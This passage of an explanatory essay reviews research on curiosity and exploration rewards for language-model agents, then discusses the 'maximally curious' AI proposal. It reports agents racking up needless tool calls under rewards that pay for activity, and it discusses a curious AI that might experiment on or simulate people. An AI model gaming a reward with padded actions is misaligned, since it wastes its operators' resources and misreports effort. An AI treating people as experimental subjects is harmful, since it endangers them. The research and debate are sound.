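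Rewards that don't penalize unnecessary calls can make this much worse. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a chemistry agent earned credit for necessary calls and received no penalty for extra ones. It made 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 were needed, and about half were repeats. In 97 percent of episodes, it used up its allowance without giving an answer. When the rewards also accounted for unnecessary calls, the agent made close to the number of calls the questions required.

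Some designers reward activity on purpose. *LexiHorizon* (2026) adds a bonus for each tool call, up to 30 calls, but only if the answer earns some credit, so an agent can't earn the bonus through searches alone. But an agent that could answer correctly after 3 calls can still add about 0.12 to a base reward of 0.9 by making 27 more, unless a separate penalty for repetition applies.

Agents can also learn misleading cues. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on factual questions with a label resembling a web index and on mathematics problems without one. The agent later searched the web for 40.1 percent of school mathematics problems with the label, compared with 0.9 percent without it. A penalty for calls that another model judged unnecessary reduced the rate to 0.2 percent. Labels that suggested programming had much less effect on searches, so the effect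 depended on the label's meaning as well as the training reward.

No published study appears to show a deployed language-model agent taking needless real-world actions because of a curiosity reward. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since companies generally don't publish the full rewards they use to train commercial agents.

### What current agents lack

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current language-model agents explore by chance and not out of curiosity. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed rewarding learning progress in 1991, is one of the authors. They reserve the word "curious" for a system that does four things:

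1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. It improves those predictions from what it observes during the current task.
3. It chooses actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. It keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context.

Open-ended curiosity also requires the system to choose what to investigate. An agent studying a new material might generate many hypotheses, test them in any order and add the failures to its context. A curious agent would instead predict the result of each experiment under competing hypotheses, then run the experiment that best distinguishes between them.

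By this standard, Dai and colleagues' bonus isn't curiosity because it concerns the model's own text. Agents that store notes or useful code also fail to meet the standard if they don't choose actions based on what they expect to learn. One objection is that a model already improves its predictions as it reads new results in its context. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may meet the first two conditions, but argue that it doesn't by itself meet the other two.

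If an agent doesn't choose actions based on what it expects to learn, it can't overvalue a trial by misjudging how much the trial would teach it. But it could still seek novelty out of habit if a bonus in training rewarded it for doing so. An agent that meets all the conditions for curiosity could also run a real trial when a simulator would have been enough, because none of those conditions requires it to consider the trial's drawbacks or easier ways to get evidence. Amayuelas and colleagues leave open how to balance curiosity against the agent's task.

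Other evidence suggests that current agents explore too little. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) had language models repeatedly choose among actions with unknown payoffs, a standard test, and varied the actions' names. Informative names made the models explore less and rely more on what already seemed best. This helped when the names matched the payoffs but severely hurt performance when they didn't. If a control panel labeled 40 percent "optimal", such an agent might never try 70 percent. Negative rewards led to much more exploration than equivalent positive ones, perhaps because of how rewards usually appear in the models' training text.

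In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in the environments where agents worked. In a set of everyday digital tasks, one model saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in 97.54 percent of attempts but used it in 0.53 percent. On command-line tasks, agents found the solution in about 80 percent of runs and opened or ran it in 37 to 50 percent. More reasoning raised one model's rate of opening or running the solution on these tasks from 11 to 37 percent. Some agents may have left the solutions alone because using them looked like cheating, and newer models may behave differently.

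These findings are compatible with excessive tool use, because an agent can repeat a familiar search many times and still overlook an unfamiliar option. Limiting calls would save effort but wouldn't make the agent investigate that option, and a bonus for every call could lead to more of the same searches.

### The "maximally curious" proposal

Elon Musk has argued that curiosity could make a very powerful AI safe. *Musk startup aims to develop 'pro-humanity, maximally curious' AI* (Milmo, 2023) reports that when he launched xAI in July 2023, Musk said a "maximally curious" AI, one trying to understand the universe, would be "pro-humanity". His reason, quoted by Fortune (2023), was that "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity". The blogger Scott Alexander objected in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that when researchers take an interest in fruit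 flies, it "rarely ends well" for the insects. A curious AI might experiment on people, or scan them and study simulations instead. The best reply is that it might just observe people and let them work things out for themselves, as Video Highlight's *Elon Musk xAI "Maximize Understanding of the Universe"*, a summary of a video, suggests. Interfering would spoil some of what an observer hopes to learn. But an AI that wanted only information would leave people alone only as long as watching taught it more than experimenting, and experiments can often reveal causes that observation can't. Simulations wouldn't necessarily protect people either, because if the AI could learn everything it wanted from them, curiosity would give it no reason to keep real people.
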